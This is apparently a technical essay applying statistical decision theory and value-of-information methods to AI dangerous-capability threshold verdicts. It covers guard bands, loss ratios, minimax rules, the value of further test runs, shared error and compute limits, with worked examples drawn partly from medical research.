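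Medical researchers usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. Manski objects that these numbers have no basis in statistical theory and don't reflect the size of the losses from such errors. Health economists have had an alternative since at least 1999, when Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* took a decision-making approach to evaluating health technologies. That paper is listed first among the research in the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, which describes work that Britain's health care assessors have used.

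The loss ratio implied by a 5% limit also depends on the shape of the losses and the decision criterion. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews work by Tetenov that assumes losses grow in proportion to the size of the mistake and the decision-maker guards against the worst case. Under those assumptions, a 5% test corresponds to a ratio of about 102 and a 1% test to about 970. The usual ratios of 19 and 99 assume fixed losses. They also assume a flat prior when the percentage is a test's error rate rather than a posterior probability.

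The choice of which error to limit to 5% matters even more. Evaluators could assume that a model is below the threshold unless statistically significant evidence shows otherwise. In the running example, they would then clear any model that scored up to about 58%, including one that solved 55 of 100 tasks and had an 84% chance of having crossed the threshold. This is also a 5% rule, but it implies a loss ratio of 1/19.

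Manski gives a medical example of the same problem. In an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19, 19.2% of treated patients died, compared with 25.0% of those given standard care alone. Because the difference wasn't statistically significant, the researchers concluded that there was no benefit. Manski replies that standard care for a new disease did not deserve such deference. According to *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation*, the burden of proof often doesn't shift even when the aim is to reduce harm.

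### Objections to expected loss

Many people doubt that anyone can put a number on catastrophic harm. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable risk estimates the main limitation of *risk thresholds*, which are explicit limits on the probability and severity of harm. Reliable estimates are lacking because there are few past incidents to learn from and some dangers may be unforeseen. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not base decisions on the estimates alone.

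Later work suggests the problem persists. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, though it favours measurable probabilities tied to harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" because they lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set any quantitative limit.

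The usual reply is that every cutoff implies a value of R, even if no one estimates it. This is a good reason to state the ratio openly, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Giving a range, as the table does, is more honest than giving a single figure, and it shows which scores the uncertainty affects.

A tiny probability of an enormous loss could also outweigh all the other losses. If a missed crossing also carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe (roughly a year of world economic output), the expected harm rises by $1 billion and the guard band widens from 6.4 to 8.2 points. The band is 11.8 points at one in 10,000 and 15.5 at one in 1,000, yet no available evidence could distinguish between the three probabilities.

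The band still grows slowly, so even this disagreement moves it by only about seven points. However, at one in 1,000 the evaluators must be 99.9% sure that the model has not crossed the threshold. If there is a 1% chance that the test badly understated the model's ability, no score may be enough to make them that sure. They would then need a different kind of evidence, which seems reasonable when the stakes are that high.

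Some regulators give large accidents more weight than expected loss would. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the probability of an accident killing 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year, and of one killing 1,000 people to 1 in a billion a year. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times less likely.

The party that makes the decision may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose a company expects to pay for all the safeguards but to suffer only a fifth of the harm from an attack, through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguards then prevent $200 million of the company's own losses, so its private loss ratio is 1 instead of 9 and its best guard band is zero. If it expected to bear less than a tenth of the harm, it would do better never to add safeguards.

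This objection applies to letting the company choose the losses, and the same arithmetic works with society's losses. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the acceptable level of risk. Setting that level before the results are known also makes it harder for a company to rationalise whatever it finds. The company may still be tempted to produce low risk estimates or stop testing early, so someone outside it should check its work.

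Finally, harm may not rise sharply at the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk and often leave out external factors such as who the attackers are. Anterola and colleagues add that the same model could be acceptable for vetted customers but not for the public. A single capability threshold cannot reflect such differences unless the developer ties it to a plan for releasing the model.

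Even with the release conditions fixed, harm may rise steeply but smoothly. Suppose an attack takes eight consecutive steps, and the model's chance of success at each equals its true success rate. If safeguards would prevent $1 billion of harm at a success rate of 50%, they would prevent $100 million at about 37.5%, which is enough to cover their cost. The narrow band calculated earlier for smoothly rising losses was based on a loss from a missed crossing that starts at zero at the threshold. In this example, a 50% threshold is more than 12 points too high, and the evaluators should clear only models that score about 35% or less. A misplaced threshold can therefore matter more than the choice of R.

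### Rules that need less information

When people can't agree on the losses or the prior, evaluators can use rules that need less information. One such rule caps the error probability by setting the band so that a model exactly at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of being cleared. In the running example, the band is 8.2 points whatever the prior, so a badly chosen prior can't distort it. But the rule takes no account of false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 45% would fail to be cleared 74% of the time, compared with 61% under the 6.4-point band.

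*Minimax loss* means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Manski describes the equivalent rule in medicine as "intentionally ultra-conservative". Clearing the model could lead to $1 billion of harm, while requiring safeguards costs at most $100 million, so the evaluators require safeguards. They would do the same if the model had solved 5 tasks out of 100, because it could still have crossed the threshold undetected. Testing is therefore pointless for a threshold verdict under this rule, since no score could change the decision.

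*Minimax regret* uses the test results and needs no prior. Regret is the extra loss from giving the wrong verdict instead of the right one. Before the test, the evaluators calculate each decision rule's expected regret at every possible true capability by multiplying the chance of a wrong verdict by the extra loss it would cause. They then choose the rule whose largest expected regret is smallest.

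With fixed losses, the largest regrets occur at the threshold, where errors are most likely. Let a be the chance of clearing a model there. The regret is 9 × a for a model exactly at the threshold and almost 1 × (1 − a) for one just below it. A wider band lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when

9 × a = 1 − a.

This gives a = 10% and the same 6.4-point band as expected loss with a flat prior. If losses grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold, at a ratio of 9 to 1, the band is 4.1 points, close to the 4.3 points for expected loss.

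| Rule | Guard band (points) | Highest score that clears | Verdict at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, fixed losses, flat prior | 6.4 | 43.6% | Crossed |
| Error probability capped at 5% | 8.2 | 41.8% | Crossed |
| Minimax loss | No limit | None | Crossed |
| Minimax regret, fixed losses | 6.4 | 43.6% | Crossed |
| Minimax regret, proportional losses | 4.1 | 45.9% | Cleared |

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) likewise finds minimax regret less conservative than conventional 1% or 5% tests, because it accounts for the size of the loss as well as the chance of error. Using it can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Manski describes a melanoma surgery trial whose designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival. Multiplying the two gives an acceptable regret of 0.85 points. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and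 Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to keep regret that low, even after counting a common side effect of the surgery.

Opocher notes a common criticism of minimax methods, which is that the worst case can be implausible. In the running example, the rule protects against a model that is almost exactly at the threshold. An evaluator with good evidence that such models are rare would do better to use that evidence.

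Minimax regret still needs a loss ratio. If the evaluators apply it to the full ranges in the worked estimate, they must use the largest possible loss for each error, about $30 billion for a missed crossing and $300 million for a false alarm. The ratio is then 100 and the band is 11.6 points wide. Anyone who wanted a wider band could get one by proposing a higher maximum for the harm, so minimax regret is a poor way to settle a dispute about losses.

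The parties may not need to agree on a loss ratio. People whose ratios range from 1 to 49 would all clear a model that scored 39% and all treat one that scored 51% as having crossed the threshold. For scores in between, they could agree to collect more evidence. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) extends minimax regret to this situation, with a heavier weight on the worse error and a cost for follow-up data. Under the best rule, the decision-maker collects more data if the result falls between two cutoffs and acts at once otherwise.

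## How much further runs are worth

For the model that scored 44%, even the better verdict, "crossed", has an expected loss of 0.88 units. More tasks would make an error less likely, but running them takes money and time. The evaluators therefore need to know how much a further batch is likely to reduce the expected loss.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in a 1961 book on statistical decision theory. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* credits them as the first to do so. Health economists, who call the subject *value of information*, now use the method to decide whether a clinical trial is worth funding.

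### The most that any test could be worth

The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the expected loss that the evaluators would avoid by learning the true capability before they decide. If they knew θ, they would always give the right verdict and lose nothing. The EVPI is therefore the whole of the present expected loss:

EVPI = min(R × p, 1 − p),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. In the example, that is 0.88 units, or about $88 million at the worked estimate's $100 million per unit.

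The developer should turn down any test that costs more than the EVPI of $88 million, however good it is. A test that costs less may still not be worth its price, because no real test reveals the true capability exactly.

The figure also depends on the prior. Evaluators who had expected a success rate of 40%, give or take 10 points, would get an EVPI of 0.58 after the same 44 successes, and those who had expected 55% would get 0.80. Evaluators with the narrow prior of 35%, give or take 5 points, would get 0.01 and conclude that testing is almost worthless, so if their prior is overconfident, they may skip the tests that would reveal it.

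### Predicting what a batch will save

The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is how much a given batch of further runs is expected to reduce the loss, before subtracting the cost of the runs. The evaluators calculate it before running any of the new tasks, as follows.

1. From the present posterior distribution for the true capability, predict how likely each possible result of the batch is.
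2. For each result, update the probability of a crossing from p to a new value, p′.
3. Take the better verdict after that result, which has an expected loss of min(R × p′, 1 − p′).
4. Average these losses over all the possible results, weighting each by its probability.
5. Subtract the average from the present expected loss.

In symbols,

EVSI = min(R × p, 1 − p) − average of min(R × p′, 1 − p′).

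Suppose the developer considers running 100 new, independent tasks of the same kind as the first 100. The evaluators would then have 200 results, with a standard error of 5/√2, or about 3.5 points. The guard band would shrink from 6.4 points to 4.5, and the model would be cleared if its combined score were below 45.5%. Since it solved 44 of the first 100 tasks, it would need to solve no more than 46 of the second 100.

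The evaluators also need the chance of such a result. They don't know the model's true success rate, and the new score would have a chance error of its own. When both are taken into account, the prediction for the combined score after m new tasks is a bell curve centred on 44% with a spread of

5 × √(m/(100 + m)) points.

For 100 new tasks, the spread is also 3.5 points. The chance that the combined score is 45.5% or less is Φ(0.42), or 66%. The next table splits the possibilities by verdict and by the truth about the model, using the bell-curve approximation and ignoring rounding to whole tasks.

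| Verdict after 100 more tasks | Model is below the threshold | Model has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 64.3% | 1.8% |
| Treated as crossed | 24.2% | 9.7% |

Missed crossings contribute 9 × 0.018 = 0.16 units of expected loss, and false alarms contribute 1 × 0.242 = 0.24 units. The total expected loss after the batch is 0.40 units, compared with 0.88 now, so the EVSI is 0.48 units, or $48 million in the worked estimate.

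The same calculation for other batches gives these values.

| New tasks | EVSI (units) | Share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 200 | 0.59 | 67% |
| 400 | 0.68 | 76% |
| 1,600 | 0.79 | 89% |

The first 25 tasks reduce expected loss by more than the 300 that take the batch from 100 to 400. The EVSI rises towards the EVPI of 0.88 but never exceeds it. These figures assume new, independent tasks and no shared error. Shared error would lower the limit on what more runs could achieve.

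The savings come from fewer false alarms, not from catching more dangerous models. Without the new batch, the evaluators would require safeguards, so they could not miss a crossing. With it, they accept a 1.8% chance of missing one to cut the chance of a false alarm from 88.5% to 24.2%. This is a good trade under the stated losses, but the developer gets most of the benefit while the public bears most of the added risk.

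With one success fewer, a score of 43%, the evaluators would have cleared the model, with an 8.1% chance of a missed crossing. Another 100 tasks would reduce that chance to 1.7% but introduce an 18% chance of a false alarm, for an EVSI of 0.40 units. Further testing can therefore protect the public or spare the developer a false alarm, depending on which verdict it might overturn.

### When there is no neat formula

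The running example is easy because one number describes the model's capability and the errors are close to bell-shaped. Medical researchers usually face several uncertain quantities, such as how common a disease is, how well a drug works and what it costs. Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*, showed how to handle such cases with *Monte Carlo simulation*, which generates many imaginary outcomes at random and averages them.

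Evaluators could do the same for an AI test. They would draw a possible true success rate from the posterior distribution, simulate the new tasks for a model with that rate, choose the better verdict given the simulated result, and record the loss. After many thousands of repetitions, the average loss is the expected loss with the extra data.

The slow part is working out the best decision after each simulated result, which can require a second simulation inside the first. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut in which the analyst simulates many pairs of a true state and a study result, then fits a curve that predicts the benefit of each action from the result alone. That curve replaces the inner simulation, and the researchers provide free software for the calculation.

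A medical example shows the same diminishing returns. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) examined a formula that predicts which heart attack patients will die within 30 days. It had already been checked on 500 patients, and they estimated how much American doctors would gain from checking it on more. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 2%, perfect information would be worth as much as correctly identifying 1,004 more high-risk patients a year. A further study of 1,000 patients would provide the equivalent of 806 of those, and studying more than 4,000 would add little.

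Sadatsafavi and colleagues get the national figure by multiplying the gain per decision by the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year. A threshold verdict is usually a single decision, and its losses already reflect the stakes, so its EVSI doesn't need to be multiplied this way.

### Subtracting the cost of runs and delay

The net value of testing is

EVSI − cost of the runs − cost of the delay.

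The *expected net benefit of sampling* is Jackson and colleagues' term for a study's EVSI minus its cost. A batch is worth running if its expected net benefit is positive, and the best batch is the one for which it is highest. *Value of Information* points out that this requires benefits and costs to be on the same scale. That is a serious obstacle in the heart attack example, where the benefit is a number of patients and the cost is a research budget, but a smaller one here, because the evaluators already had to put both losses in common units to set the guard band.

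Runs can be very cheap. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents on openly available models, puts the price of computation at about $2 for three attempts at its task and $8 for ten. Long simulated cyber attacks cost more, and so does writing new tasks. But even at $100 per task, the recommended batch in the running example would be about 15,000 tasks, and evaluators would run out of new, independent tasks long before that.

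The delay caused by further runs is likely to matter more than the expense of the runs themselves. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, an economic study of a diagnostic test, counts the delay in making and carrying out a recommendation as part of the cost of further research. An AI developer might lose sales during the delay, and users might wait longer for a useful model.

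Suppose the evaluators can run 50 new tasks a day and each day of waiting costs $5 million. The delay then costs $100,000 per task, or 0.001 units, and the price of computation hardly matters.

| New tasks | EVSI | Cost at 0.001 units per task | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
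| 400 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 0.79 | 1.60 | −0.81 |

The best batch size is about 150 tasks, which would take three days to run. At that size, one more task reduces expected loss by about as much as running it adds. Any batch between 100 and 200 tasks comes within 0.02 units of the best net value, so the exact size isn't critical. With a batch of 1,600 tasks, the evaluators would learn far more about the model, but the developer would be worse off than with no further testing.

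At ten times the price, the best batch falls to about 10 tasks, with a net value of only 0.06 units. At a tenth of the price, it rises to about 790 tasks, with a net value of 0.66. Any fixed cost, such as the time needed to set up the test environment, doesn't change the best batch size, but it can make the batch not worth running. For the batch in the table, this happens if the fixed cost is more than 0.40 units.

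Metrologists reach the same answer by finding the amount of measurement that minimizes total cost. Pendrill (2010), in *Optimised uncertainty and cost operating characteristics*, calculates this total by adding the cost of testing to the cost of the wrong decisions that remain. One application is the gap between a car's body and its doors or other closing panels, where a poor fit makes customers unhappy. In the running example, the total is 0.88 units with no further testing, 0.49 with 150 more tasks and 0.61 with 400.

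The calculation assumes that the model stays out of use until the verdict. If it is already in use without safeguards, delay also prolongs the danger. In the worked estimate, safeguards on a model over the threshold would prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year. This model has an 11.5% chance of being over the threshold, so each week without safeguards adds about $4.4 million in expected harm.

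Researchers more often choose a sample size for precision than for its effect on a decision. *Identical Runs, Different Results* calculates that telling apart the agents it observed on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Whether those runs are worth their cost depends on how the result would be used.

The two approaches can give quite different sample sizes. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) planned a check of a formula that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. One of their precision targets required 1,181 patients, while the other targets required at most 522. The additional 659 patients would raise the expected benefit to patient care by only 8.8%, so they recommended 522.

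### Where testing is worth most

The value of a batch depends heavily on the score so far. The next table keeps the standard error at 5 points and the loss ratio at 9.

| Score on the first 100 tasks | Probability of crossing | Better verdict now | EVPI | EVSI of 100 more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.003% | Clear | 0.0003 | under 0.0001 |
| 35% | 0.1% | Clear | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 2.3% | Clear | 0.20 | 0.07 |
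| 43.6% | 10% | Either | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 44% | 11.5% | Crossed | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 46% | 21% | Crossed | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 50% | Crossed | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 55% | 84% | Crossed | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 98% | Crossed | 0.02 | under 0.0001 |

Further testing is worth most at 43.6%, the lower edge of the guard band, where the expected loss reaches its maximum of R/(1 + R), or 0.9 units. At 30% and at 60%, the evaluators can be almost sure of the right verdict, so even perfect information would reduce the expected loss very little.

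If a model scores exactly at the 50% threshold, 100 more tasks are worth only 0.05 units, about a tenth of their value at 44%, even though its true side of the threshold is least certain there. The 50% chance of a crossing is so far above the 10% cutoff that the second batch would change the verdict only if it scored below 41%, which has a 10% chance of happening. At 44%, the second batch has a 66% chance of changing the verdict.

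With R = 9 and 100 tasks, extra testing is therefore most useful for models that score within about three points of 43.6%, and developers who save it for models that score right at the threshold are choosing the wrong models.

A higher loss ratio moves the edge further down and can make testing less valuable for a particular model. With R = 99, the edge is at 38.4%, so a score of 44% is a reason to apply safeguards. For the model with that score, 100 more tasks are then worth 0.18 units instead of 0.48, because the combined score would have only a 26% chance of falling below the edge and removing the need for safeguards.

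European regulators face a similar question about how much testing to require. Under EU law, the burden of a measure must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators begin with cheap tests, which may be enough to rule out elevated risk if the model clearly fails them. If the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk, evaluators would move on to more realistic and expensive tests.

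This agrees with the table for models that score far below the guard band, but less well for those far above it. A score of 60% suggests a high risk, but more testing would almost certainly not change the verdict. Harder tests could still be worthwhile if the first ones were too easy to trust, or if a higher threshold came next.

Mougan and colleagues call it an open challenge to weigh an evaluation's informational value against its burden. Value-of-information analysis is one way to do this, if someone supplies the losses and a prior. But they judge an evaluation by what it reveals about a risk, whereas the EVSI is narrower and counts only what the evaluation contributes to a decision. A precise measurement of a model at 30% might reveal a lot about the risk and still have an EVSI near zero.

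### Results that could not change the action

The EVSI is positive only if some possible results would put p′ on the other side of the 10% cutoff from p. Before the batch, the evaluators cannot predict whether the new evidence will raise or lower the probability of a crossing, so the average of p′ over all possible results equals p. If every possible result left p′ above 10%, the evaluators would require safeguards whatever happened, and their average expected loss would be the average of 1 − p′, which is 1 − p. They already face that loss without the batch, so the EVSI would be zero.

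Further testing can be worth little even when it could change the verdict. If the evaluators ran one more task and the model failed it, the score would be 44 out of 101, the probability of a crossing would drop to about 9.9%, and they would clear the model. But the two verdicts have almost the same expected loss at that probability, so the EVSI of the single task is less than 0.01 units.

*Sequential Decisions* states a basic theorem of Bayesian decision theory that a person does strictly better by waiting for more evidence if waiting has no cost and the evidence has even a small chance of changing the decision. The theorem doesn't cover evidence that has a cost or could not change the decision.

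Jackson and colleagues give the example of an authority considering a policy to cut air pollution from transport. The authority will adopt the policy only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The expected number is about 375, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 800, so the authority should keep things as they are. Learning that the true number was 200 or 400 would not change this decision. If the authority learned that the number was 700, it would adopt the policy, for a gain equivalent to 200 strokes prevented. The EVPI is the average of these gains, most of which are zero.

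The EVPI can be zero even when the estimates are uncertain. In the heart attack study, it was zero when the cutoff for treatment was a predicted risk of 5% or 10%. The researchers still did not know exactly how accurate the formula was at those cutoffs, but using it was the best choice for every level of accuracy they considered plausible. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), which is about dividing work among language models on a limited budget, similarly calls a decision *settled* when one allocation is best for every set of scores consistent with the evidence.

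In these examples, the evidence was too one-sided to change the decision. A threshold test also has no value for the decision if the developer has already decided whether to apply stronger safeguards before releasing a model, regardless of the score. The developer then loses the cost of running the test.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this for companies that monitor AI agents after release. If a company can't adjust its repairs in response to evaluation results, the gross value of the evaluations is zero and their net value is minus their cost. They conclude that a company can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

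They give a small example in which an agent has exactly one of two equally likely faults. The fault will cause a loss of 10 units unless engineers spend 1 unit to repair it.

| Repairs the engineers can make | Expected gain without testing | Expected gain with testing | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Engineers who can make both repairs don't need to know which fault is real, so testing only saves them an unnecessary repair. Those who can make only one need the test most. The value of the test therefore rises and then falls as the engineers' capacity grows.

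Zhang and Esposito also followed a real evaluation program for an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. The reviews produced new findings about every two weeks, but the company changed the production agent only three times in five months. The rate of critical failures rose for several weeks after the first change in April, peaked at about 6.3% in May, and fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the problems found in the spring had not yet been fixed.

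If they are right, the company was short of repairs and would have gained little from more frequent scoring. But the evidence for that is weak. The company may have preferred to bundle its changes into a few releases, which would produce the same pattern. Changes to the code also didn't cluster after new findings, since 63% came within seven days of one, compared with 67% expected by chance. But a simulation showed that this check would often miss a real link, so it can't settle the matter.

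The program may still have prevented some harm. The same reviewers scored a test version of the agent, and their average rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 in late June. That decline never reached the production version. No record shows whether the engineers held the changes back because of the scores or had found the problem themselves.

Zhang and Esposito could not measure what the program was worth because the company had no unevaluated agent to compare with, so they calculated what it would need to achieve to break even. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month, and by September the company was receiving about 428 fewer interview-related complaints a month than expected from the earlier pattern. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the program pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time. Using September also favors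 the program, since the average reduction from June to September was much smaller.

Evaluation results also go out of date. The interviewing agent's measured reliability shifted even when the company had logged no change to it, perhaps because the supplier had updated the underlying model or different people were applying for jobs. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new batch (plausible range 1 to 21), the company could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest release had occurred. A capability verdict on a fixed model should last longer, but new tools or better prompting can make the same model more capable. An EVSI calculated for the old setup would then overstate how long the benefit lasts.

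To find out whether findings affect decisions, Zhang and Esposito recommend that companies record which finding prompted each change when they make it. For a threshold test, a developer can go further by writing down before the runs which results would lead to which action. *From More to Better* (2026), a discussion of how companies evaluate AI products, likewise argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions. These can be decisions other than release. For example, a test of one debugging skill may be worth running only because it helps developers fix a weakness. In that case, evaluators should not count the test towards the threshold verdict.

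## Choosing which further test to run

The EVSI figures so far assume that every extra run uses a new, independent task and that the test has no shared error. Evaluators could also repeat the old tasks, improve *elicitation* (the prompting, tools and computing power that bring out a model's ability), or use a different kind of test, such as a study of people working with the model. These options reduce different parts of the error, so the best choice depends on which part is largest.

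### Repeats and new tasks

Chance error comes partly from the draw of tasks and partly from the model's inconsistent answers. Let B be the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. For n tasks run r times each,

SE = √((B + W/r)/n).

Repeating the same tasks shrinks only the W part, while adding new tasks shrinks both parts. If B is 0.15 and W is 0.10 in the running example, they add up to 0.25, which gives the standard error of 5 points for 100 tasks run once each.

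| Test | Total runs | SE (points) | Guard band (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 100 tasks, 10 times each | 1,000 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited repeats | No limit | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The evaluators gain less from 900 repeats than from 100 new tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this split for AI evaluations and also concludes that further repeats have little effect once W/r is small compared with B.

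A common mistake is to count 1,000 runs on 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results. Evaluators who do this would calculate a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 4.0 and use a guard band of 2.0 points instead of 5.1. They would then clear a model that scored 47%, even though there was a 23% chance that it had crossed the threshold.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split on real models. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two prompts. Counting every run as independent made the error bars about half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct error bars by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, because the models either solved a problem on all five attempts or failed it on all five about 80% of the time. The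 limit in the running example is also 23%, so repeats help more there than they would for the median model. The models ran at a setting that makes answers fairly predictable, and repeats would help more at a more random one.

Repeats can still be the better purchase if new tasks are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per task is

r = √((W/B) × (cost of a new task/cost of a run)).

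With the split above, evaluators should run each task about eight times if a new task costs 100 times as much as a run, and only once if the two cost the same. Two or three runs per task are useful in any case, because evaluators cannot estimate B and W separately from single runs.

The formula also assumes that the evaluators care about tasks outside the test. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only the fixed set matters, B drops out and repeats are enough. The threshold in the running example concerns all tasks of the relevant kind, so B stays in. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that repeats are also more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then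 cancels out. It doesn't cancel in a threshold verdict, which compares one model with a fixed number.

New tasks add less information when they are variants of one another. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled after accounting for which questions shared a passage. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (g − 1) × ρ, where g is the number of tasks in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 100 new hacking tasks were 25 variants of each of four templates, with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 29 independent tasks.

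### Why ignoring shared error overstates the value of runs

Suppose the evaluators also think that their test could be wrong by about 5 points in either direction, for reasons that affect every run. This shared error is independent of the chance error, so the two combine as

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points.

The guard band grows from 6.4 to 9.1 points, and the highest score that clears a model falls to 40.9%. For the model that scored 44%, the probability of having crossed the threshold rises from 11.5% to 20%. Unlimited new tasks from the same suite would remove only the chance error, so the band could not shrink below 1.28 × 5 = 6.4 points.

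The next table repeats the EVSI calculation with the shared error included.

| New tasks from the same suite | EVSI, shared error ignored | EVSI, shared error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 0.31 |

Evaluators who ignore the shared error expect all of their uncertainty to average out, but new runs will repeat part of the error in the earlier ones. With 100 new tasks, they would clear the model at a combined score of up to 45.5%, which has a 66% chance of occurring. The correct limit is 42.2%, and the chance of a score that low is only 30%. The batch is therefore much less likely to change the verdict than they think. If delay adds a loss of 0.001 units per task, the batch of 150 tasks that they would consider ideal has a net value of about 0.02 units instead of 0.40.

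The scatter of the results doesn't show how large the shared error is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot that varies the choices evaluators normally hold fixed, such as the wording of the prompt and the AI model that grades the answers. In a pilot on a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%.

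Other work on AI graders supports the same conclusion. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that error bars based on resampling only the questions were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow because they did not account for the grader. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), adding graded items made predictions worse in at least two cases, apparently by reinforcing the grader's systematic errors.

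A hacking test that a computer scores automatically has no such grader, but a pilot can still vary its prompts and tools. A pilot can't detect a mistake that every variant shares, so Messing treats whether the graders are right as a separate question that requires outside evidence.

Evaluators can compare all four options if they have a rough estimate of the shared error. The table assumes that better elicitation would reduce the shared error to 2 points, and that the second test has 100 tasks and errors as large as the first test's but independent of them.

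| Purchase | Chance error (points) | Shared error (points) | Guard band (points) | EVSI (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Nine more runs of each old task | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 new tasks | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 0.13 |
| Better elicitation on the old tasks | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 0.25 |
| A second, different test | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 0.31 |

In the best case, the second test is worth as much as unlimited runs of the first. It is probably worth less, because two tests by the same team are likely to share some mistakes. The figures leave out costs, which differ far more between these options than the EVSI does.

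### Compute limits and other elicitation problems

Poor elicitation usually biases a score downward. Evaluators who expect it to lower the score by 5 points on average should add those points back before they apply the guard band. The model that scored 44% would then be treated as having scored 49%, with a 44% chance of having crossed the threshold.

One common cause is a limit on how much computation a model may use on each task. Evaluators usually express the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that fixed limits can systematically understate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI measured the length of hacking tasks by the time a skilled person would need, and estimated the length at which the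 best models succeed 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The size of the effect depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared six models' scores at typical and much larger inference compute limits on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

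| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
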